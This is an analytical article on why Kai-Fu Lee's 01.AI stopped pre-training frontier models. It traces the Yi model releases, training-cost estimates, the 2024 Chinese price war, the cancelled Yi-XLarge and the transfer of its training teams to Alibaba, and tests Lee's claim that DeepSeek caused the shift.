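# Kai-Fu Lee's argument that DeepSeek ended 01.AI's frontier model ambitions

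## What Lee said in July 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee told Bloomberg why his company, 01.AI, had stopped building its own AI models. Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to compete with the best language models. By the time Bloomberg published the interview on 20 July, the company was selling business software that runs on models other companies had built and released for free.

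Lee attributed the change to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, freely downloadable R1 model had shaken the industry in January 2025. He said this "DeepSeek moment" had changed the cost structure of training AI systems, that only a few firms with practically unlimited resources could now justify building a model from scratch, and that everyone else needed another business. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) paraphrased all three claims the next day.

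The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* quotes Lee as saying that the handful of companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" "could" still justify the cost and that everyone else "needed" a new business model. The Chinese technology site 36Kr attributes the balance-sheet phrase to Bloomberg instead, and the verb tenses suggest that 36Kr is right. A person speaking about the present would more naturally say "can" and "needs", while reporters shift verbs into the past when they paraphrase. Lee's remark about his plans for a stock market listing, by contrast, appears to be a direct quotation. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes him as saying "We're aiming for 2027", and 贝隆 (2026), in *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界*, gives the same sentence in Chinese from Bloomberg's television interview. It is therefore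 safest to attribute the view about balance sheets to Lee but treat the phrase as reported speech, since the wording may well be Bloomberg's.

Lee said little about training itself that week. In the article, which is close to an advertisement for 01.AI, 贝隆 argues at length that open models ruined the economics of training, but does not attribute that argument to Lee. The remarks attributed to Lee are narrower. He said that a mature ecosystem was forming in the industry, and that he was glad of the choice because 01.AI's spending had fallen sharply over the past year.

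An interview from the month before is better evidence of what Lee thinks. In *对话李开复*, a conversation for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宋 (2026) asked him how 01.AI had moved from training models to its present work. Lee called it a commercial judgement. He said that building general-purpose models was "a war of resources" and that the industry was bound to end up concentrated. He and his colleagues had asked themselves how much money they would have to raise to come first, and how likely they were to succeed. So Lee plainly believes that few companies can afford to compete. The claim about DeepSeek's role depends on paraphrase more than the rest of the July statement does.

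### Lee and 01.AI

Venture capitalists ask the question about money and odds of any start-up, and Lee has been one since 2009, when he started the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Before that, he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, worked at Apple, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in China in 1998 and launched Google's Chinese business in 2005. Most of these dates come from Tech Buzz China's *LEE Kai-Fu (李开复)* (2026), a profile in a directory of Chinese AI researchers.

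01.AI was founded in May 2023, according to the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*. The South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation* reports that it was valued at more than $1 billion in less than eight months, after a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit. The press soon counted it among the "AI Tigers", China's leading model start-ups of 2023 and 2024. TechNode (2025) lists it with Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, while The Next Web leaves out Baichuan and includes DeepSeek.

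As of 2026, 01.AI has about 240 employees. It adapts models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and builds software around them that lets executives ask questions about their own company's data. It has moved its headquarters to Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, according to 新华网's *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026), an interview on the Xinhua news agency's website. State-backed investors there have invested hundreds of millions of yuan in the company, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

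### Building a model and adapting one

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, a computer uses these numbers to calculate which word is likely to come next. The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Pre-training is the first stage of making a model and usually the most expensive. In this stage, the training software goes through trillions of words, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make that word a little more likely. "Building from scratch" means doing one's own pre-training. The companies that do this at the largest scale are mostly trying to build a frontier model, one whose performance is at or near the best available at the time.

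Pre-training builds a model from scratch using a very large set of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set, to suit it to a task or a customer. Pre-training is a bit like compiling a general encyclopaedia, which takes hundreds of contributors years. A hospital that wants a reference work for its nurses would instead pay a couple of editors to spend weeks revising the medical entries in an existing encyclopaedia and adding the hospital's own procedures, which is closer to fine-tuning.

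Whether the hospital can do this depends on the publisher. The publisher might keep the volumes locked up and answer readers' questions by mail for a fee, which is roughly how OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models. Or it might release the full text for anyone to copy and amend, much as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of their models. These models are called open-weight because the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, which other people can download, run on their own machines and change. Open weights matter a good deal to 01.AI because its software runs on the customer's premises. The Next Web reports that business buyers increasingly insist on keeping sensitive data in-house.

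Mixture of experts is a design that makes a large model cheaper to train and to use. Suppose the encyclopaedia has twenty volumes and a good index. The reader owns all twenty but takes down only one to answer a given question. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks a few blocks of parameters for each word, and the computer leaves the rest idle. (The comparison is too tidy in one respect. The blocks seldom divide up by subject the way volumes do.)

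Some arithmetic shows how much this can save. A common rule of thumb for the computing work in pre-training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word × words of training text

Strictly, the count is of word fragments, called tokens. Pre-training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations if the model uses every parameter for every token. If it uses only 50 billion parameters for each token, pre-training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth as many. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, the smaller job takes about 2.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips costs a little over $4 million, compared with about $83 million for the larger job. The real advantage is smaller than twentyfold because the machines still have to hold all one trillion parameters in memory, and a model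 that uses a twentieth of its parameters at a time is usually weaker than one of the same size that uses them all.

The $4 million in this example is a final-run cost, the computing cost of the one training run that produced the released model. For the encyclopaedia, the equivalent is the contributors' wages for the months they spent writing the published edition. It excludes the trial editions the editors scrapped, the years they spent working out a method, and the building. A model's total development cost also includes the failed runs, experiments, staff, data and hardware, and can be many times larger.

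Journalists often mix up the two. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had trained its model, by the company's own account, for "only $6 million", and called this pocket change next to what OpenAI or Google spent. The $6 million is a final-run cost, and comparing it with another company's total AI spending makes the gap look far wider than it was. A start-up that mistook the figure for the full cost of building a model would run out of money well before it had one.

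### What Lee's argument leaves open

Semafor's account of Lee's argument leaves out a step. If DeepSeek showed that a good model could cost less to train, more companies should be expected to build models, yet Lee concludes that fewer should. The missing step is open weights: DeepSeek made a good model cheaply and then gave it away. After that, a start-up could charge for its own model only to the extent that it was better than the free one. Similarly, a publisher has little reason to compile a new encyclopaedia, even cheaply, when its customers can copy a good one for nothing. The new one would have to be clearly better, which would make it expensive. The word "justify" is therefore important, because a company may be able to pay for pre-training and still have no good reason to do it.

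Even if that reasoning is sound, it may not be why 01.AI stopped pursuing frontier models. The dates cast doubt on whether DeepSeek caused the retreat. *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), another Huxiu (虎嗅) article, about a speech Lee gave to his staff, dates the announcement that most of 01.AI's pre-training team would join Alibaba to 2 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Huxiu therefore credits 01.AI with foresight, saying that it changed course first and so had more room to manoeuvre when R1 came out.

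01.AI withdrew in stages. TechNode reported in January that Lee was giving up only the pre-training of trillion-parameter models, in favour of smaller and faster ones. By March, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*, the company had stopped training its own language models and relied entirely on DeepSeek's. R1 came out after the decision of 2 January and so cannot have caused it, but it could well have caused the more complete withdrawal that followed. DeepSeek had also released cheap open-weight models before R1, and these may have influenced the January decision.

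Lee's general claim is that only a few very rich firms can still justify building models from scratch. He has a stake in this claim because he is seeking investors for a company whose whole plan assumes it. Several of 01.AI's old rivals have acted as if it were false. 虎嗅 names Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun as companies that continued pre-training. Three days after Bloomberg published Lee's remarks, Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot had just released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had topped several benchmarks. Moonshot was also close to completing a funding round at a valuation of just over $30 billion.

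No evidence could count against Lee if every company that keeps training, including one worth $30 billion, were treated as the sort he had in mind. His earlier statements are easier to test. In Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025), he named the companies he expected to dominate: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China, and perhaps xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States. He did not name Moonshot or Zhipu.

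Lee has also said that Chinese companies raised less than 10% of what the American giants did, and so tried to train with less than 10% of the computing power. The undated remark appears in *Kai-Fu Lee*, a page of interview transcripts on the site CEOInterviews.AI. By that measure, China's model builders never had close to unlimited resources, yet several still build models from scratch. Whether they can justify this depends on how much money they earn and lose by doing so, and on how good the models are.

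## 2023 to October 2024: the Yi models and the larger model that was cancelled

Between November 2023 and October 2024, 01.AI released three flagship language models, Yi-34B, Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning, and cancelled a larger fourth, Yi-XLarge. The cancellation matters to Lee's argument because he says he made that decision more than six months before DeepSeek released R1.

Lee wanted 01.AI to become the Microsoft of the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), he set up three teams at the outset: one to train models, one to build the computing systems underneath them, and one to make applications. Alibaba led a $250 million funding round. Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*, reported that 01.AI had stockpiled Nvidia processors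 before American export controls took effect and that Alibaba provided more H100s, the Nvidia chip then usually used to train leading models. The second part of the $250 million had still not arrived in May 2024.

### Yi-34B and the argument over Llama

01.AI published its first models, with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters, on 2 November 2023. Young, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) published the technical details four months later in *Yi*. They chose 34 billion because a model of that size, once compressed, fits into the 24 gigabytes of memory on a high-end gaming card and is still large enough for complex reasoning. To make up for the modest size, they trained it on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, about three times the amount that would have used their computing power most efficiently. The extra training was needed only once, and the model took less computing power to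 run than a larger one would have.

Pre-training the 34-billion-parameter model on 3.1 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a hundredth of the work for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter for every token. At the same assumed chip speed and rental price, the final run would have cost about $900,000. The team put much of its effort into the text, preferring 3 trillion carefully filtered tokens to 10 trillion rough ones. It then fine-tuned the model on fewer than 10,000 sample conversations, each of which an engineer had checked.

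Yi-34B was very good for a free model. It scored 76.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which had twice as many parameters, scored 69.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 83.0. Yi-34B beat GPT-4 on Chinese exams but did only about half as well on programming. On its project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI claimed first place among open models on two public leaderboards as of November 2023.

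Yi-34B was further from the frontier in users' votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In December 2023, Yi-34B's chat version had a rating of 1110, just behind OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1117 and far behind GPT-4 Turbo at 1243.

Within two weeks of the release, 01.AI faced criticism over Yi's similarity to Llama. A developer who posts as ehartford on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture with two components renamed. (A model's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations, not the numbers set by training.) He called Yi an excellent model and only wanted the names changed so that software written for Llama would work with it. Chinese media took 01.AI's use of different names for a cover-up.

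TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) reported that 01.AI first responded by telling Chinese outlets that the design was based on GPT's proven structure. Its open-source director, Richard Lin, then apologised on Hugging Face for an "oversight", saying that engineers had renamed the parts during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* reported that the company also denied intending to hide the model's source. The New York Times returned to the matter in February 2024, writing that Lee's start-up had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data.

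If that meant 01.AI had started from Llama's trained parameters, Yi-34B would have been a fine-tuned model, and the company would not have shown that it could build one from scratch. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, rebutted the article. It argued that the features that set Llama 2 apart from the original 2017 design all came from published research outside Meta, so copying the architecture gave 01.AI nothing that wasn't already public. Meta had released neither its training data nor its training software, so 01.AI had to produce both itself. Young and colleagues state that their code is based on Llama's. It was poor manners not to say so in November, but 01.AI did the pre-training itself.

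### Yi-Large and the plan for Yi-XLarge

The two sizes of Yi were trained on the same text, so the team could compare them to see the effect of size. The larger model averaged 40.8 on mathematics and the smaller 18.6. Young and colleagues concluded that reasoning depends strongly on size, and they expected further growth to produce "even stronger frontier models". This view was common at the time and drew on scaling laws, the observation that language models improve fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power.

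Yi-Large followed on 13 May 2024. It had more than 100 billion parameters, according to *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4* (Cheng, 2024). The "trillion" in the headline of Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’* is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese word for a hundred billion. The *Yi-Large Model Card*, on Nvidia's website, describes it as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. This time 01.AI did not release the parameters and instead sold access to the model. A week later Yi-Large ranked seventh among 44 models on Chatbot Arena and tied with OpenAI's new GPT-4o for first place in Chinese.

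At the launch, Lee said that 01.AI had begun training Yi-XLarge, a much larger mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, and that his team could predict when the training would finish and how far the model's reasoning would improve. About a week later he held a press call, which Wenxuecity (2024) reproduced in Chinese. A reporter asked whether still larger models made sense. Huang Wenhao, who led model training, replied that 01.AI would always pursue them, because its mission was AGI and it believed in the scaling law. Lee added that he wanted the best model in China at every size. He admitted that he had less than a tenth of the training chips that Google and OpenAI had, but thought his engineers got more out of each one.

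But Lee had also been stressing profitability and affordability. Hetzner (2024), in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*, reported that Lee told a Fortune conference in March that the "science fair phase" of AI start-ups had to end and that investors would soon ask when they would break even. Even on the day he launched Yi-Large, itself a large model, he told Rai that 01.AI cared more about making AI affordable than about building massive models. "You can build a giant amazing spaceship," he said, but he asked whether it could take you from Sacramento to San Francisco.

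### The cancellation

01.AI never released Yi-XLarge. Lee explained why in a January 2025 interview with the Chinese business publication LatePost, which appears in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). He said that after releasing Yi-Large, he and his colleagues realised it was neither fast nor cheap. They could either spend more chips and money on a bigger model or build a company that supported itself with smaller ones. They gave up Yi-XLarge "between May and June".

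The finances make this easy to believe. Lee said in the same interview that the 5,000 to 10,000 chips needed for huge models cost $200 million to $300 million a year. At that rate, chips alone would have used up the whole Alibaba-led round in about a year.

Lee also told LatePost that he turned away from very large models because the scaling law was slowing down. He guessed that going from 100,000 chips to a million might bring only the value of 300,000 chips. But he said he realised this in September and October 2024, too late to have influenced any decision in May or June, so cost is the explanation that fits the date.

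The date depends on Lee's memory, and he had a motive to put it early. He was talking to LatePost amid rumours that 01.AI had run short of money, and he insisted that the change of course was not "a passive adjustment". If his date is right, the company dropped its largest model within about six weeks of the call on which Huang promised to keep building larger ones, which is possible in a start-up. 01.AI's October release supports at least the outline of his account. The new flagship was a fast, cheap model, and its developers compared it with Yi-Large as the previous generation, with no Yi-XLarge in between.

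Lee's account is a little misleading because he presented mixture of experts as the cheaper approach 01.AI took instead of Yi-XLarge, which was itself a mixture-of-experts model. 01.AI had originally planned to use the design to reach a trillion parameters, but ended up using it to save money.

### The price war of May 2024

May 2024 was a bad month to launch an expensive model like Yi-Large. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an ancestor of R1, that month, published its weights and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens. DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which draws on Reuters, reports that Alibaba's cloud unit then cut the prices of a range of its models by as much as 97%, and that Baidu, Tencent and others followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that summer that he did not care about the price war and was interested in AGI.

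Yi-Large cost 20 yuan per million tokens, according to KrASIA's *01.AI's newest closed-source model said to outperform GPT-4 across six benchmarks*. This was less than a third of the price of GPT-4 Turbo but twenty times the price of DeepSeek-V2, which cost 1 yuan per million tokens.

On the press call that Wenxuecity reproduced, Lee refused to compete on price. He said a Tesla does not get cheaper because other cars cost less, and "we are Tesla". He doubted that customers with demanding work would mind paying a dozen yuan per million tokens instead of a few. He said that if Chinese rivals would rather be ruined than let anyone else win, 01.AI would sell abroad.

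The price war may have led 01.AI to cancel Yi-XLarge. This is a reasonable inference, but Lee did not mention the price war when he explained the cancellation to LatePost, and DW's account of the price cuts does not mention 01.AI. The two events fell within weeks of each other, and "neither fast nor cheap" implies a comparison with other models. On 13 May Lee was advertising Yi-Large as a bargain next to GPT-4 Turbo, but by the end of the month Chinese customers would no longer have considered it one. A trillion-parameter successor would probably have cost even more to run.

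If the inference is right, DeepSeek did help push 01.AI away from the frontier, but earlier than the "DeepSeek moment" Lee named in 2026. It would have done so through DeepSeek-V2, which lowered the price at which anyone could sell a model, whereas Lee's later argument is about the cost of training one.

### Yi-Lightning

01.AI responded with Yi-Lightning on 16 October 2024, five months after the Tesla comparison. The model cost 0.99 yuan per million tokens, a twentieth of the price of Yi-Large and just under what DeepSeek had charged in May. Lee told TMTPost that the company still made a small profit at this price. He later put it at a thirtieth of the price of GPT-4o, which implies that OpenAI charged about $4 per million tokens, presumably an average of its separate input and output prices.

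Chen, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* how they cut the running costs. They split the experts, the blocks that the router picks from, into smaller ones and let the router pick more of them for each token, which gives it more possible combinations. Splitting them very finely slowed training, so they settled on a moderate split.

Routers also have a bad habit of sending most tokens to a few favourite experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty during training:

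penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that each expert receives, P is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and α sets the penalty's weight. With four experts and an even spread, the sum in brackets is 4 × (¼ × ¼) = ¼, so the penalty is α. If one expert gets everything, the penalty is 4α. The team found that demanding balance from every expert was too restrictive, so they put most of the weight on balancing the load within small groups of experts and gave the original penalty a thousandth of that weight.

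Yi-Lightning also saved memory. While a model writes an answer, the computer stores intermediate results for all the text so far, which take up a lot of space in a long conversation. In Yi-Lightning, three out of every four layers use only nearby text, and the remaining layers share their stored results. Together, these measures cut the memory needed for those results by up to 82.8%.

Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place with a rating of 1287, two points above the May version of GPT-4o. The two models were effectively level, since a two-point lead on a chess-style scale means winning about 50.3% of the votes. Lee concluded that 01.AI was five months behind OpenAI. Results on the standard tests in the technical report are more mixed. The table includes two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2.5.

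| Test (higher is better) | Yi-Large (preview) | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.8 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 62.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 73.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 75.6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.3 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 82.1 |
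| WildBench (users' requests, graded by GPT-4o) | 55.3 | 65.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 57.9 |

Yi-Lightning was clearly better than Yi-Large, but Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone could download, beat it at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that their model did better with voters than on tests because they had tuned it to human judgements and had not, for example, trained it to present mathematical answers in the format that tests expect. This is probably partly right, and Yi-Lightning led Qwen on WildBench. Still, its advantage over free models was small. Lee told LatePost that no company should be obsessed with pre-training once its results are no better than those of open models. By these figures, 01.AI was close to that point three months before R1.

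Lee said that the pre-training had used 2,000 chips for a month and a half and had cost a little over $3 million. The technical report contains no figure to check this against, but 2,000 chips running for 45 days come to 2.16 million chip-hours, or about $1.40 per chip-hour, which is low but believable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* compared the $3 million with the $80 million to $100 million that OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. This comparison is somewhat favorable to 01.AI, since GPT-4 was more than a year and a half old by then and later developers had learned from it. The $3 million also covers only the final training run. A company that wants to develop a next model must keep its chips busy all year, which would cost about $24 million for 2,000 chips at the same rate, excluding salaries.

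In October 2024, amid reports that some of China's six leading model start-ups had given up pre-training, Lee told TMTPost that 01.AI would "never abandon" it. He said a production run cost three to four million dollars, which the leading companies could afford. He expected fewer companies to do pre-training in future because of the expense, but said that neither money nor chips would prevent any of the six from doing it if they had the talent and determination.

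## December 2024 to January 2025: the training teams move to Alibaba

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before DeepSeek released R1, Lee explained why most of 01.AI's pre-training staff were leaving for Alibaba. Less than three months earlier, he had promised that the company would "never abandon" pre-training. Some of the reasons he gave in January match those he gave in 2026, but he did not cite DeepSeek as a reason at the time.

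### From the notices to the denial

The pre-training team had lost its leader months earlier. Huang Wenhao, who had said in May that 01.AI would always pursue larger models, joined ByteDance in August 2024, according to *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report ...* (Wu and Lu, 2025), an article for the financial news service Yicai. Li Xiangang, another core member, went back to a property company at about the same time. Lee told LatePost that big companies were poaching people with "sky-high salaries".

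*AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) transcribes an on-stage interview that Lee gave at a conference in China on 7 December. He said that 01.AI told its researchers to avoid overly ambitious AGI experiments. He added that in the early days of computing, IBM built huge, expensive machines while Microsoft and Apple brought computers to everyone, and that 01.AI had chosen to follow Microsoft and Apple.

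About a week later, 01.AI gave notice to its pre-training team and its infrastructure team, which built and ran the computing systems. By the end of December, the pre-training staff had offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba division behind the Qwen models, and the infrastructure staff had offers from Alibaba Cloud. KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, the English version of a 36Kr interview, credits these dates to Lee. But 36Kr had published the same sequence before it interviewed him, so the dates may come from 36Kr's own sources. Lee told LatePost that 01.AI had carried out the change "in this month", meaning January.

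The difference of a few weeks matters little, because DeepSeek's V3 model, released on 26 December, almost certainly didn't prompt the move. Lee said that he saw the need for the change by the third quarter of 2024 and then took it up with Alibaba, and a week over Christmas and New Year is too short to negotiate the transfer of two teams.

On 2 January, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced an "industrial large model joint laboratory". It would combine their research and sell the results through Alibaba Cloud's model platform, according to Futu's *Alibaba Cloud has reached a Global Strategy partnership with Zero One Everything*. ("Zero One Everything" is a literal translation of 01.AI's Chinese name.) The partnership covered technology, business and "talent", but the announcement did not otherwise indicate that staff would change employer. Huxiu later dated the announcement of the staff transfer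 to 2 January, but the transfer became widely known only on 6 January.

That evening a rumour spread online that 01.AI was selling its pre-training team and computing resources to Alibaba Cloud as a package. Yicai then reported that the two sides had agreed on a price. Lee denied the sale on WeChat the same night. According to a Jiemian News analysis reposted by the financing site 扬帆创投, he wrote that he did not know why anyone would spread such a rumour, and that it had been withdrawn as fast as it spread. The company formally denied the rumour in the early hours, and Lee spoke to 36Kr and LatePost the next day.

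### Layoff, transfer or sale

| | Press reports and rumours | Lee's account |
|---|---|---|
| The staff | 01.AI laid off both teams entirely, including the people in Silicon Valley, and Alibaba offered them jobs (36Kr, as summarised by TechNode) | People who wanted to train very large models joined the laboratory (KrASIA), and a small training and infrastructure team stayed (Wallstreetcn) |
| The money | Alibaba Cloud agreed on a price for about 60 pre-training staff (sources of Wu and Lu) | 01.AI did not sell the team, and the deal was "not a company asset acquisition" (Wallstreetcn) |
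| The chips | 01.AI was selling its computing resources too (the rumour of 6 January) | 01.AI owned no chips and trained its models on rented ones (KrASIA) |

36Kr and Lee described the same event but disagreed mostly about whether the staff had any choice. When 36Kr asked him about this, Lee said he would rather not go into details. If 01.AI gave notice in mid-December and the offers came only towards the end of the month, the staff spent the time in between not knowing where they would work, and "layoff" seems the fairer word. LatePost reported that most of the two teams went to Alibaba, whereas 36Kr had said that all of them did.

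The accounts of the money conflict less than they seem to. A company does not own its employees, so Alibaba could have paid 01.AI for letting employees leave without acquiring any assets. When LatePost asked Lee whether Alibaba owed any other fees, he replied that it was "not convenient" to disclose the details, which does not rule out a payment.

An unnamed insider quoted in the analysis that 扬帆创投 reposted thought a package sale was implausible, because Alibaba's own models were already strong and a buyer would need a very good reason to take over a whole team. The insider described 01.AI as parting with its people piecemeal, partly to settle accounts with investors. Alibaba was the only investor that 01.AI had publicly named. Wu and Lu report that Alibaba had lost several members of its own pre-training team and was eager to find someone to lead its AI strategy.

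The figure of 60 looks a little high for pre-training staff alone. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, published that December, credits 44 people, 14 of them for pre-training and 12 for infrastructure. Yicai's sources may have counted both teams, or included junior staff the report does not credit.

Lee's answer about the chips is the hardest to reconcile with earlier evidence. Rai reported in spring 2024 that 01.AI had a stockpile of Nvidia processors, and the technical report describes "our large-scale GPU cluster" (GPUs are the chips used for training). Another company may have held the processors and rented them to 01.AI, or 01.AI may have disposed of them by January.

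### How the press and investors took it

On the morning of 6 January, the business magazine Caixin Weekly published *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers* (Liu, 2025), a cover story that described China's six leading model start-ups as having steadied themselves for the time being. Liu put the value of four of the six at more than 20 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) each, but 01.AI was not one of the four. By that evening, people were asking whether 01.AI still had a training team.

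LatePost called the move the first major change of direction that a highly valued Chinese model start-up had publicly announced. Jiemian judged that 01.AI was the first of the six to openly give way to an internet giant. It called the choice pragmatic and thought the company was in some trouble but in no danger of sudden collapse. In the blog post *Top AI Players Are Consolidating*, Kirhat (2025) treated the laboratory as a sign of consolidation in a market where Alibaba Cloud had just cut the price of one of its models by up to 85%.

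Weak sales of consumer products were part of the trouble. In May 2024, 01.AI expected its overseas productivity apps to bring in more than 100 million yuan that year. Lee now said the whole company had earned a little over 100 million yuan, with 20% to 30% coming from paid overseas products. Jiemian calculated that those products had brought in about 30 million yuan, less than a third of the forecast.

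Investors had been gloomy about the group for some time. Zhu Xiaohu, a partner at the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, had told Jiemian that the best outcome for the six was a sale to a big technology company, though he doubted they could offer a buyer any skill it lacked. He predicted that no independent model company would exist in five years, since prices had already fallen below cost. Another investor, whom Jiemian did not name, said some of the six had enough cash for two or three years and the poorer ones for a little over one. On that estimate, 2025 was the poorer companies' last year to become self-supporting.

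Lee said there was "no probability at all" that the start-ups would fail altogether. But he expected that within three years nobody would call any of them a large-model company, just as nobody calls a food delivery service a mobile internet company.

### Lee's reasons: money, chips and revenue

Lee told both interviewers that only large companies could still afford to train the largest models. He said Chinese start-ups could not get enough chips and raised far less money than American ones. Investors would ask hard questions of a start-up spending $500 million a year, he said, even if it had raised more than $1 billion. LatePost added that ByteDance was reportedly about to spend $7 billion on AI models in 2025, more than all of China's leading model start-ups had raised combined. ByteDance was also moving its Beijing model researchers into the building where Lee had founded 01.AI.

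Investors were also asking about revenue much sooner than they used to. Lee recalled that earlier Chinese AI companies, such as the image recognition firm SenseTime, had six to eight years to progress from winning prizes and publishing research to having accounts fit for a stock market listing. The model start-ups faced the same questions in less than two years. He argued that a start-up should now treat chips as an ordinary business expense, like computers or travel, and be able to say what each purchase would earn. A company whose losses were five, ten or twenty times its revenue would fail that test.

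Lee put the yearly chip bill for very large models at $200 million to $300 million, about 15 to 22 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue. This gap is the strongest part of his case, and it holds whether or not larger models were worth building for other companies.

### Diminishing returns

Lee also said that adding chips was bringing less and less improvement. In his illustration, going from one chip to ten gives the value of 9.5 chips, while going from 100,000 to a million may give the value of only 300,000. In the second case, the buyer would be paying ten times as much for three times the value.

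He had explained the cause at the December conference. When chips train one model together, each processes its share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change, and then the chips have to exchange results so that all of them continue with the same model. Suppose a step takes eight seconds of calculation and two of exchange. Doubling the number of chips cuts the calculation to four seconds, but the exchange now involves more machines and might take three. The step then takes seven seconds instead of ten, so twice the chips give about 1.4 times the speed.

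As the system grows, the exchange takes up a larger share of the time. Lee said in Sun's transcript that with a million chips, most of the time would be spent moving data. He also thought that doubling from 100,000 chips to 200,000 would give performance closer to that of 100,000. This roughly matches his other example, in which ten times the chips give three times the value. At that rate, twice the chips give about 1.4 times the value, equivalent to about 140,000 chips.

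A shortage of text made matters worse. Developers had already used much of the good writing on the internet, so they did not have enough new text of the same quality to train their growing systems.

The figures are guesses, and 01.AI had no experience at anything like that scale. More importantly, they don't explain why 01.AI should stop. It had trained Yi-Lightning on 2,000 chips, and by Lee's own reasoning, chips added at that scale still return most of their value. If anything, diminishing returns help labs with fewer chips, because the leaders' extra spending gains them less of a lead. Lee had made almost the same point in October, when he told TMTPost that 01.AI was only about five months behind even though others were training with 100,000 chips. Diminishing returns do make it harder for a start-up to overtake the leaders by growing, since each gain in quality costs more than the last.

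Lee was inconsistent about how much doubts about scaling laws influenced the decision to stop training very large models. He told LatePost that it had taken only a year "to go from believing in the Scaling Law to doubting it". In an interview with 36Kr on the same day, he said that the decision did not come from such doubts, and that 01.AI was leaving the work to a company that could afford it. The second account fits better with the rest of what he said and did, including sending his staff to a laboratory that he described to KrASIA as doing research on scaling laws.

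### Alibaba's model as a teacher

Very large models were still useful to 01.AI because their outputs could help train smaller ones, a technique called distillation. Lee said the large model can label training examples for the small one or write new training text. He said that models like Yi-Lightning stop improving after a certain amount of data, but that good synthetic text can improve them further.

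Lee believed that Anthropic was already working this way. It had released the small and medium versions of Claude 3.5 but not the largest, Opus. He understood that Opus was good but too slow and expensive to sell widely, and that competitors who could buy access would train their own models on its outputs. He thought Anthropic did better to keep it in-house and use it to improve the medium-sized model.

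01.AI could not afford to build a large "teacher" model, so Alibaba would build one and 01.AI would concentrate on the smaller models trained with its help. LatePost asked whether this meant clinging to a more powerful partner. Lee did not object to the description, and said that a company can make a great phone app without rebuilding Android.

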